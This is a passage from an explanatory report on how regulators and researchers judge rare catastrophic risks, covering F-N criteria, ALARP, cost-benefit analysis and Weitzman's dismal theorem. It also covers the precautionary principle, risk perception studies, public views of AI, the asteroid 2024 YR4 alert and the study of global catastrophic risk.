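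F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority had proposed a more direct rule for reactors in 1967. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, Farmer based it on the acceptable frequency of accidents of each size, measured by how much radioactive iodine they released. On a graph of frequency against size, such a rule is a limit line that slopes downward, so larger accidents must be rarer. On logarithmic scales, a slope of −1 means that an accident ten times as large must be ten times as rare, and a slope of −2 means a hundred times as rare.

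### Limits on individual risk

American regulators took almost twenty years to adopt numerical goals for reactors. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that advises the NRC, suggested limiting the chance of an accident about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner to one in a million per reactor per year. After Three Mile Island the committee drafted a fuller set of goals, which gave extra weight to accidents with many early deaths. If its coefficient of 1.2 is used as an exponent, as is usual in such formulas, an accident with 1,000 early deaths counts as about 4,000 deaths.

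The NRC's final policy of 1986 has no such weighting. It has two numerical objectives:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes.

If other accidents kill 1 person in 2,000 each year, for example, the limit for prompt deaths is 1 in 2 million. The NRC notes that the policy is not a regulation, though it has influenced which safety improvements the commission requires.

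Neither objective depends on how many people an accident would kill, a point the advisory committee made about the cancer objective in 1985. Reactors with 100 and 100,000 neighbours could both meet the objectives, although an accident at the second might kill a thousand times as many people. The commission partly made up for this by proposing a separate guideline that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation. The commission had left sabotage out of an earlier version of the goals because it saw no basis for measuring that risk.

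The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, also sets limits on the risk to individuals. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* puts the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. HSE considers a risk below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. It admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the risk of death in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) was about 1 in 13,000, well within the limit for workers.

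Limits of this kind protect people from bearing an unfair share of risk, but they don't account for whether deaths would occur steadily or in a single catastrophe. Each person's risk can be the same in both cases, as in the earlier comparison of one death every year with a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths.

### Limits on large accidents

F-N criteria deal with this problem by drawing a limit on the F-N curve. HSE's criterion has one fixed point, at which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years.

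The anchor figure comes from Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where many people lived near large industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The figure therefore reflects a political judgement about one place, and HSE then applied it to other major industrial sites.

To cover accidents of other sizes, analysts have to extend the anchor into a line. With a slope of −1, the highest tolerable frequency of accidents with at least N deaths is

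F = 0.01 / N

The Netherlands chose a much stricter line for hazardous installations. It allows accidents with at least 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, and has a slope of −2:

F = 0.001 / N²

The chlorine depot from the earlier example had a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing at least 50 people. That is half the limit at HSE's anchor point but 250 times the Dutch limit. The depot would also fail the extended British line, which allows 300 deaths only once in 30,000 years. Whether a site may operate can therefore depend on the slope chosen.

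A slope of −1 treats large and small accidents fairly evenly, because it allows accidents with 10 to 100 deaths to contribute as many expected deaths as those with 1,000 to 10,000. The Dutch slope of −2 reflects an aversion to large accidents, and it can favour an option that kills more people on average. For example, a plant that kills 100 people once in 5 million years would fail the Dutch limit, but one that kills ten people once in 100,000 years would pass, even though it causes five times as many deaths in the long run. Some aversion is reasonable, since a very large accident can overwhelm hospitals and destroy whole communities, but a slope of −2 gives large accidents a lot of extra weight.

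Extending both lines to the whole human population gives absurdly small numbers:

| Deaths | British anchor, slope −1 | Dutch line, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1.6 in 10²³ |

No analysis could show that a real activity meets the limits in the last row. An analyst using only historical records would need 2.4 trillion years without a disaster, over 170 times the age of the universe, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the British limit held. A theoretical argument would not be enough either because, as with the colliders, the chance of a flaw in the argument would far outweigh so small a risk. Even the natural risk of extinction might exceed the limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that this risk is likely below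 1 in 870,000 a year, but that bound is almost a million times too high to show compliance.

The lines were not meant for judging global catastrophes. HSE says that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It also covers one site at a time, so ten sites that each just meet the limit together pose ten times the risk of one site. This is a modest problem for local accidents, because each town faces only its own site, but everyone faces the risk of a global catastrophe from every site.

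### As low as reasonably practicable

Once a company meets a fixed limit, it has no reason to reduce the risk further unless another rule makes it do so. In Britain that rule is ALARP, which requires a company to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". A 1949 court case about a coal mine, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, established the usual test. A company may refuse a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

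British regulators combine this test with the limits on individual risk. Above the upper limit, a company must reduce the risk "almost irrespective of cost", according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards. Between the limits, it must show that the risk is ALARP. Below the lower limit, the legal duty still applies, but following good practice is usually enough.

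No law defines "grossly disproportionate". *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, repeats factors that a former head of HSE suggested at a public inquiry. For risks to the public, a measure's cost might be grossly disproportionate if it is more than about twice the benefit when the risk is low, or around ten times the benefit when the risk is higher. For risks to workers, the suggested factor was up to three.

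Suppose the chlorine depot could buy thicker tanks for £6.5 million, halving the chance of every kind of burst. The calculation would go as follows:

1. Bursts cause 0.065 expected deaths a year, so the new tanks would prevent 0.0325.
2. Over a working life of 40 years, they would prevent 1.3 expected deaths.
3. The cost per death prevented is £6.5 million / 1.3, or £5 million.
4. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, so the tanks cost five times their benefit.

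The depot would have to buy the tanks if the factor were ten, but not if it were two. The higher factor seems appropriate because the depot is close to HSE's limit for large accidents. Tanks that worked equally well but cost £26 million would cost £20 million per death prevented, which would be grossly disproportionate on either factor. The depot could not refuse for lack of money, because ONR does not consider whether a company can afford a measure.

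This calculation counts 2,000 deaths in one night the same as 2,000 separate deaths, although HSE allows a higher value for risks that people are especially averse to. It also depends on the estimated probability of a burst. If bursts were ten times as likely as estimated, the tanks would cost £500,000 per death prevented and would be worth buying whichever view one takes. A factor of ten therefore protects against a tenfold underestimate of the risk, but not against an error as large as the one in the NASA managers' estimate for the Shuttle.

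ONR says that such calculations should never be the whole argument. In most cases, inspectors check whether the company follows relevant good practice, meaning controls that have proved adequate in similar circumstances. This works well for cranes and pressure vessels. For a new technology, there may be no established practice, so the company has to argue from first principles, and ALARP is much weaker in practice.

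Some people in the nuclear industry think ALARP has gone too far. NEI Magazine quotes criticism that it sometimes works as a "ratchet", requiring ever lower risks even when the benefits are negligible. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, set the national standard for tolerable risk. In March 2026 the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and to have experts clarify what counts as tolerable in the nuclear sector. It criticised ONR's target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources.

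Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported on 30 September that some of the clarifications, including definitions of risk, were over 90 days late. The outcome could also have important consequences for health and safety law in general, according to Nail (2025) in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*.

The government's case is strongest for routine radiation, where inspectors can measure the dose. It is weaker for meltdowns, because a safety margin, even if it looks wasteful when the risk estimate is right, protects people if the estimate is wrong.

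### Cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis drops the extra margin and requires only that benefits exceed costs. To include deaths, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which HSE calls the value of preventing a fatality. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay £10 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay £1 million to prevent one expected death, so the value is £1 million. This figure describes how people trade money against small risks. HSE stresses that it is not the value society would put on a real person's life.

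Valuing lives by what people would pay to reduce small risks becomes less reliable as disasters grow. People who would pay £10 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death would not accept £1 million to die, so analysts cannot simply scale the figure up to a near-certain death. The method also leaves out what a society would lose beyond its individual members, such as its institutions or future generations.

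Future losses also need a discount rate, which reduces their value for each year of delay. A loss of £1 trillion in 200 years counts as about £137 billion today at 1 per cent a year, but only £2.7 billion at 3 per cent. Economists often derive the rate from the formula

r = δ + ηg

Here δ is a preference for the present, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people grow richer. If δ is 1 per cent, η is 2 and consumption grows by 1 per cent a year, the discount rate is 3 per cent. If a disaster makes consumption shrink by 1 per cent a year, the rate is −1 per cent, and future losses count for more than present ones. An analyst who discounts a catastrophe at the rate for normal growth therefore assumes that the catastrophe will not make people poorer.

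Regulators do not always accept discounting. ONR expects companies to protect future generations as well as the present one, and usually rejects arguments that a company should put off dismantling a reactor because future costs count for less.

### The dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the chance of an extreme loss can break cost-benefit analysis altogether. His result, known as the dismal theorem, arose from work on climate change. It runs roughly as follows:

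1. An extra pound is worth more to someone who is poor. If η is 2, every halving of consumption makes it four times as valuable.
2. Nobody knows how bad the worst outcomes could be. Analysts have to estimate not only the most likely outcome but also the spread around it, and with limited data the uncertainty about the spread produces a fat (or heavy) tail, as in a power law.
3. To find the expected value of an extra pound in the future, the analyst multiplies its value in each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results.
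4. In a fat tail, the value eventually rises faster than the probability falls, so the sum has no limit.

For example, if the probability that consumption halves z times is 0.01/z⁴, the chance of a single halving is 1 per cent.

| Halvings of consumption | Value of an extra pound | Probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 in 100 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1 in 62,500 | 0.016 |
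| 10 | about 1 million | 1 in 1 million | about 1 |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 1 in 16 million | about 69,000 |

The last column keeps growing, so the least likely outcomes dominate the total. Taken literally, the theorem means that people today should give up almost everything to secure one more pound for that future. Weitzman did not recommend this, but concluded that the results of cost-benefit analysis can depend heavily on how analysts treat outcomes they know almost nothing about.

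William Nordhaus, an economist known for his models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and an extra pound becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. People's behaviour does not fit the second condition, since they accept small risks of death for minor conveniences. Nordhaus also pointed out that societies can learn as a slow disaster such as climate change unfolds and change their policies before the worst happens.

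The economist Robert Pindyck argued that any ceiling on the value of an extra pound makes the total finite. With a ceiling, a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one if it gives enough weight to moderately severe outcomes. Pindyck also noted that climate change is one possible catastrophe among others, such as pandemics and nuclear terrorism, and a society cannot spend nearly all its income on each of them.

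A ceiling on the value of a pound does not remove the problem Weitzman identified, although Nordhaus and Pindyck are right that the infinity comes from the mathematics and not from the world. In the illustration above, the disasters contribute about 5 to the total if the value stops rising after ten halvings, and about 500,000 if it stops after twenty. Nobody has evidence about how people would value a pound after that many halvings, so the analyst's choice of ceiling largely determines the answer.

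### The precautionary principle

If the probabilities are this weak, a regulator might do better not to rely on them. Under the best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, a lack of full scientific certainty about a threat of serious or irreversible damage is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Stronger versions require anyone who proposes an activity to prove that it is safe.

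HSE uses a moderate version. As uncertainty grows, it gives more weight to the consequences and less to their estimated likelihood, and requires stricter controls, especially where the harm could be irreversible or affect future generations. It considers a ban if an activity's benefits cannot justify its risks.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because inaction also has risks. A government that bans nuclear power to prevent meltdowns may burn more coal, which causes air pollution and climate change. The principle would then forbid both the reactors and the ban. Sunstein thinks it seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. The UK government makes a similar argument about its own nuclear rules when it says that excessive caution does harm by delaying clean power.

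Defenders respond by limiting when the principle applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner interprets it as choosing the option with the least bad worst case. He would apply it only when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, have little to gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face an unacceptable outcome under the alternatives. The threat must also be realistic, which rules out worrying that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Sunstein is himself sympathetic to a limited principle of this kind for catastrophes.

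The restricted version avoids contradiction when only one option could end in catastrophe. It is much less useful when both could, as with a technology that might prevent one global disaster and cause another. Applying it still requires someone to judge which threats are realistic, which means roughly estimating their probability.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, starts with plans instead of probabilities. Analysts use a computer to test each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions under which it fails badly, then try to improve it. They want a plan that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

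Suppose a coastal town has to choose a sea wall, and nobody can agree on how likely each rise in sea level is. The table gives invented costs in millions of pounds, including flood damage.

| Plan | Small rise | Medium rise | Large rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 60 | 200 | 120 |
| High wall | 80 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Low wall on wide foundations, raised if necessary | 20 | 50 | 100 | 20 |

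Regret is the difference between a plan's cost in a given future and the cost of the best plan for that future. The low wall's largest regret is £120 million, because it costs that much more than the high wall if the sea rises a lot. The adjustable wall's regret is never more than £20 million.

Analysts then ask what someone would have to believe to prefer another plan. The low wall has a lower expected cost than the adjustable wall only if the chance of a large rise is below 1 in 11, and the high wall only if the chance is above 60 per cent. If the town's experts disagree about the exact probability but agree that it lies between those two figures, they do not need to settle their disagreement before the town builds the adjustable wall.

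The approach works best when a plan can change as evidence comes in. It is less useful for a catastrophe that arrives without warning, or for a choice that nobody can reverse. Analysts can test plans only against futures they have thought of, so the method can miss scenarios, just as an event tree can. And if one of the futures is the end of civilisation, that loss will far outweigh every other regret in the table, which leads the town back to the precautionary principle.

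### Choosing a rule

Regulators can combine these rules, as HSE does with its limits, ALARP and precaution.

| Rule | When it suits | Main weakness for rare catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on individual risk | A known group of people bears the risk, and analysts can estimate it well | Treats a steady toll and a single disaster alike |
| F-N criterion | Accidents at an industrial site could kill tens to thousands of people | Nobody can show compliance for the largest disasters |
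| ALARP | An operator controls the hazard and can compare specific safety measures | New hazards have little good practice to follow, and the margin for error is limited |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Losses are limited, and the probabilities rest on good evidence | Discounting and the treatment of extreme losses can decide the result |
| Precautionary principle | One option could be catastrophic, its probability is unknown, and a safer option costs little | Gives little guidance when every option could be catastrophic |
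| Robust decision making | Experts disagree about probabilities, and the plan can change later | Misses futures that nobody has thought of |

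## How people perceive rare disasters, and how to inform them

Even when a regulator applies any of these rules correctly, the public may fiercely oppose the decision or ignore a danger that worries specialists. Psychologists in Oregon began measuring such reactions in the 1970s, and risk perception has been part of risk analysis ever since.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Starr had inferred which risks people accept from how they behave. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked them directly. The participants were 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, in Oregon and their spouses. They considered 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, surgery, handguns and nuclear power. Some rated the benefits to society and others the risk of death, giving 10 to the lowest item and 20 to anything twice as high. Everyone then judged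 whether each risk was acceptable, and rated all 30 items on nine scales:

- how voluntary the risk is;
- how soon the harm follows;
- how well the people exposed understand it;
- how well scientists understand it;
- how far skill or care can prevent harm;
- how new it is;
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers;
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread;
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

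The answers overlapped a great deal, with people tending to see new risks as poorly understood, for example. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions behind many correlated ratings, reduced the nine scales to two dimensions, which accounted for 80 per cent of the variation. Psychologists now call one of them "unknown risk", which is high for hazards that are new, poorly understood and slow to cause harm. The other, "dread risk", is high for hazards that are catastrophic, usually fatal and frightening at a gut level.

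Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study online with 75 Americans. The ranking of the 30 risks had hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.83), and two factors similar to the original ones explained most of the variation. Dread had become more important relative to unfamiliarity. Nuclear power was still the most dreaded item, but it had fallen to tenth place on the unknown factor.

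One result did not replicate. In 1978 people wanted the largest reductions in the risks they rated highest, but in the newer study this relationship was weak and not statistically significant. Participants in the newer study rated handguns as the highest risk, yet on average they considered the current level of that risk about acceptable. Only 33 people rated the risks, but the result suggests that people who rate a risk highly do not necessarily want more regulation. Both studies also analysed averages, which can hide a lot of disagreement between individuals.

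### Experts and the public on nuclear power

The Oregon researchers also gave the list to students, members of a business and service club, and 15 risk specialists. According to *Rating the Risks*, the League members and the students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, the club members ranked it eighth, and the specialists ranked it twentieth.

The specialists' ratings closely followed the estimated number of deaths a year and were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics. Lay people's ratings followed annual deaths only loosely. Lay people did not think nuclear power killed many people in a normal year, but almost 40 per cent expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous one, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The *Reactor Safety Study* had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths.

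The specialists were in effect using expected loss, an average that obscures catastrophes. Lay people paid attention to rare, extreme outcomes, although their estimates for these were probably much too high. The comparison is also weaker than its fame suggests. Rowe and Wright pointed out in the SRA's journal in 2001 that few studies had compared experts with the public, and that most had serious flaws. The 15 specialists included a lawyer and an economist, and none could have been an expert on all 30 hazards.

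### Small accidents as signals

In a 1987 paper in *Science*, Paul Slovic argued that people judge an accident partly by what they think it means for the future. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance because people understand trains, while a small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause a great deal of disturbance because people take it as a sign that worse may follow.

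It can be reasonable to raise one's estimate of a risk sharply after a single accident. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that a new type of plant has an accident once in 10,000 years of operation, but allows a 10 per cent chance that the true rate is once in 100 years. If one accident occurs in the first 100 years of operation, then by Bayes' theorem, the probability of the higher rate rises from 10 to about 80 per cent. The estimated frequency of accidents rises sevenfold, even if nobody was hurt. One more train crash would change the estimated frequency of train crashes very little, because thousands are already on record.

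The accident at Three Mile Island probably killed nobody, but it ruined the finances of the plant's owner and led to stricter rules and more opposition to nuclear power. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, use it to show how a society can magnify a risk. News of an event passes through "stations", such as scientists, agencies, reporters, campaigners and friends. Each station drops some of the information, interprets the rest and adds its own emphasis. People then act on what they hear, which has further effects such as falling house prices, lawsuits and new regulations. The same process can also play down a risk, as with radon in homes or driving without a seat belt.

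Experiments support part of this account. In 2015 Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier set up 15 chains of ten people to pass on information about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical. Only the first person in each chain read the original articles. The messages became shorter and less accurate along the chain, and people tended to pass on whatever fitted their existing view. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* describes a later experiment in which stress weakened this kind of effect.

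The wider framework is harder to test. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk for society to distort, but calling a reaction amplified requires a baseline, which in practice is usually the experts' estimate. *The social amplification of risk framework*, a later review, describes it as a conceptual framework, not a theory. The framework is useful for describing a controversy afterwards, but it does not predict which small accidents will cause one.

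### Neglecting scale and probability

People can also respond too little to the size of a loss. In 1993 William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Critics noted that the survey also described the losses as a small percentage of all the birds, which made the three cases seem more alike.

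In 1997, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found a related problem in how people value human lives. They asked how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Participants seem to have judged the treatment by the proportion of people it saved, so it had to save about eleven times as many people in the larger group to seem worth the same grant.

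In 2007 Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported a well-known experiment on charity in which people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about one hungry girl but $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment with about 1,000 participants and found no difference.

For low probabilities, the evidence is similarly mixed. In 2001 Rottenstreich and Hsee found that people would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of an electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. For the same chances of losing $20, the medians were $1 and $18. They concluded that strong feelings make people overlook probability. In a companion experiment, people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Many Labs 2, a replication project, repeated the kiss experiment with several thousand people and did not find the effect.

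*Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) reviews experiments on insurance decisions. In the best known, participants could insure against losses that ranged from small and likely to large and rare, at premiums equal to the expected loss. They bought more insurance against the small, likely losses, although insurance is most useful against ruinous ones. One explanation is that people ignore a danger once its probability falls below some threshold.

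When McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) auctioned insurance against a 1 per cent chance of a loss, many participants bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss, so an average would describe neither group. This split may help to explain why some people panic about a rare hazard while others ignore it.

### Public views of AI

Experts and the public also disagree about artificial intelligence. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 and published the results in April 2025. It found that 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. It also found that 51 per cent of the public felt more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15 per cent of the experts.

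Pew drew its experts from people who had presented work at AI conferences, so many of them have a professional stake in the technology. Results also depend on the question asked and the group the experts are compared with. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts were more worried about AI than the superforecasters were.

The public worries more about AI's present harms, such as bias and misinformation, than about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi found this throughout three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI as a threat to humanity made participants more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about present harms.

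### Values or mistakes?

Slovic thinks lay people have a richer idea of risk than experts do. Lay people consider whether a risk was chosen, who benefits from it and whether it could kill thousands at once. In his view, these concerns are legitimate, and a count of annual deaths leaves them out. He thinks experts and the public each have something to contribute, and that an agency that simply tries to correct the public will fail.

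Cass Sunstein accepts that some of these concerns are legitimate but thinks that many strong reactions are mistakes. He calls the main mistake "probability neglect": people picture the worst case and stop asking how likely it is. In one of his experiments, law students said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When the risk was ten times as high, they offered less than three times as much after a plain description of cancer, and less than twice as much after a vivid one. Sunstein thinks governments should inform people, calm unjustified fears, and base regulation mainly on expert analysis of costs and benefits. He also considers fear itself a harm, so reducing it can be worth some expense.

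Fear of a rare disaster can also cause deaths. Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in the SRA's journal in 2006 that about 1,500 more Americans than usual died on the roads in the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because people drove instead of flying. The same effect did not occur in Spain, where people avoided trains after the Madrid bombings of 2004 but did not drive more.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues replied to Sunstein in 2006 that people's attitudes to risk express their views of a good society, and that treating those attitudes as errors removes them from democratic debate. Their argument is persuasive for questions such as whether a town should accept a risk that mainly benefits others. It does not explain why someone would pay only a little more to remove a risk ten times as large. A reasonable compromise is to use the public's values to decide how much worse a catastrophe is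 than the same number of separate deaths, and to use evidence to estimate its probability.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Astronomers thought it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city, and that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. In early 2025 space agencies had to publish a small probability of impact that changed almost daily.

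Agencies describe asteroid threats with the Torino scale, which combines the probability of impact and the asteroid's size into a level from 0 to 10. Like a risk matrix, it has the weakness that a small difference in an estimate can move an asteroid to a different level. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination*, reports that three monitoring systems first estimated the chance of impact at about 0.05 per cent. Their estimates differed by less than a fifth, but two systems rated the asteroid level 1 and the third rated it level 0.

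By 28 January the chance of impact had passed 1 per cent, which put the asteroid at level 3. Level 3 means that new observations will most likely remove the threat, but that the public deserves to know if the encounter is less than ten years away. Only Apophis, in 2004, had reached a higher level. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which must issue a warning above 1 per cent, did so in *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025). NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) collects the agency's later updates, and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) ended the alert.

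| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact | What the agencies said |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN: almost a 99% chance of a safe pass. The figure could rise to tens of per cent but would more likely fall below 1% |
| Early February | 2.3% | NASA: "still an extremely low possibility", which might rise further or disappear |
| 18 February | 3.1% | NASA: the highest it had ever recorded for an object of this size or larger |
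| 19 February | 1.5% | NASA: the figure would keep changing over the coming days and weeks |
| 20 February | 0.28% | NASA: monitoring would continue |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN: no significant potential for an impact in the next century |

The chance of impact rose because new observations narrowed the range of places the asteroid could be, not because it had turned towards the Earth. Suppose the asteroid could be anywhere along a line a million kilometres long on the day of the encounter, with every position equally likely. The Earth is almost 13,000 kilometres wide, so it covers 1.3 per cent of that line. If new observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance of impact rises to 3.1 per cent. If further observations shorten the line until the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero.

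ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) correctly calls this rise and fall a well understood pattern, but that was no reason to dismiss the 3.1 per cent estimate at the time. The estimate already allowed for a probable fall, since about three in 100 asteroids given that probability should hit. Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'* goes too far in suggesting that the Torino scale had predicted the outcome all along.

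IAWN handled the uncertainty well by warning people early that the probability might go up. NASA's "extremely low" was a poor description of 2.3 per cent, which was more than twice the threshold for an international warning. Readers could judge the danger from the figures without relying on the adjective.

A small chance remained that the asteroid would hit the Moon, and it later rose to 4.3 per cent. NASA (2026) ruled out an impact after new observations in February 2026. It explained that astronomers now knew the asteroid's orbit more precisely and that the orbit had not changed.

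### Advice for communicators

Baruch Fischhoff, a former president of the SRA, described in its journal in 1995 how risk communicators usually learn their trade. At first they think they only have to get the numbers right, and then that they only have to tell people the numbers. Later they try explaining the numbers, comparing them with familiar risks and pointing out the benefits. Eventually they learn to treat people with respect and make them partners in the decision. Fischhoff argues that the later steps add to the earlier ones, so communicators still need accurate numbers even when they treat people well.

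Fischhoff and other researchers recommend finding out what people already believe before writing a message for them. They interview members of the public, compare the answers with what experts know, write a message that fills the important gaps, and test it on new readers. Radon, for example, decays within days, so better ventilation solves much of the problem. But they found that many people thought the gas contaminated a house permanently, which would give them little reason to test for it.

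People need some context to judge very small probabilities. In 2001 Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman gave three groups of people different figures for the yearly chance of a fatal accident at a chemical plant: 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. The groups judged the plant about equally safe. People could tell the risks apart only when they also read fairly detailed descriptions of other risks for comparison.

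Describing a risk over a longer period can also help. In the 1970s, a driver's chance of dying was about 1 in 3.5 million on one trip, but about 1 in 90 over a lifetime of 40,000 trips. In an experiment by Slovic and colleagues, 39 per cent of people who saw lifetime figures said they would wear seat belts more often, compared with 10 per cent of those who saw single-trip figures. But what people say they will do is only weak evidence of what they do.

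Comparisons can also backfire, as they did in the executive summary of the *Reactor Safety Study*. In a 1988 manual, Covello, Sandman and Slovic advised plant managers to avoid comparing unrelated risks, such as a chemical leak and smoking, because this can look like an attempt to dismiss people's concerns. But when Roth and colleagues (1990) asked people to rate the manual's examples, the ratings did not match its predictions. Even experienced communicators therefore need to test a message on its intended readers before publishing it.

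## Applying the methods to global catastrophes

Asteroid 2024 YR4 was large enough to devastate a city. A much larger asteroid, a nuclear war or a severe pandemic could cause what researchers call a global catastrophe, meaning one that damages or destroys civilisation worldwide. The term existential risk covers the most extreme cases and often means the risk of human extinction. Baum (2019) writes in *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* that people who study these dangers often have backgrounds in philosophy or cosmology, so many of them came to the subject without training in risk analysis.

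### How the two communities met

In December 2010, SRA's annual meeting in Salt Lake City included two symposia on global catastrophic risk. Seth Baum, then at Pennsylvania State University, chaired one, and Vanessa Schweizer chaired the other. Schweizer introduced Baum to Tony Barrett, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *SRA 2010 Annual Meeting*. The next year, Baum and Barrett founded the institute, a non-profit think tank, and they later worked together on the model of accidental nuclear war.

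Some of the talks dealt with problems that do not arise in ordinary risk analysis. The economist Robin Hanson wanted to use betting markets to forecast the end of the world, but no one would survive to collect the winnings. He therefore suggested trading tickets to a refuge that could survive most disasters. The price of a ticket for next March would rise if people came to think a disaster that month was more likely. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argued that societies neglect extreme catastrophes partly because no early warning prompts voters to act, and partly because the catastrophe might destroy the courts and insurers that would otherwise make someone pay.

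The institute's *SRA 2017 Annual Meeting* and *SRA 2021 Annual Meeting* list further sessions, on subjects from emergency planning to military AI. Its *Global Catastrophic Risk Session and Poster Presentation* (2019) reports that SRA's programme committee added two speakers to that year's session, including Paul Slovic. By 2025 global catastrophic risk had disappeared from the session titles, and none of SRA's specialty groups is named for it. The closest match was a keynote session on systemic risk, where a development bank and a United Nations agency discussed how climate, financial and infrastructure risks affect one another. The earlier sessions seem to have depended on a few enthusiasts.

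John Garrick, co-author of the set of triplets, is a second link. The institute named after him at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) published the proceedings of its first colloquium on catastrophic and existential risk in 2017. A year later it held a one-day workshop for about 30 invited people, alongside an international conference on probabilistic safety assessment. Baum and Barrett's institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk co-sponsored the workshop, according to the Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences' *International Workshop on Quantifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018).

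### What is preventing extinction worth?

SRA's journal has published more on extinction than its recent meetings would suggest. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), Jason Matheny applied cost-effectiveness analysis to asteroids:

1. An asteroid large enough to wipe out humanity has roughly a 1-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth this century.
2. A system to detect and deflect asteroids would cost $20 billion and halve that chance.
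3. Without such a disaster, humanity might last another 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion, or 16 million billion years of life in total.
4. The system would therefore save 0.0000005 × 16 million billion, or 8 billion, expected life-years, at $2.50 each.

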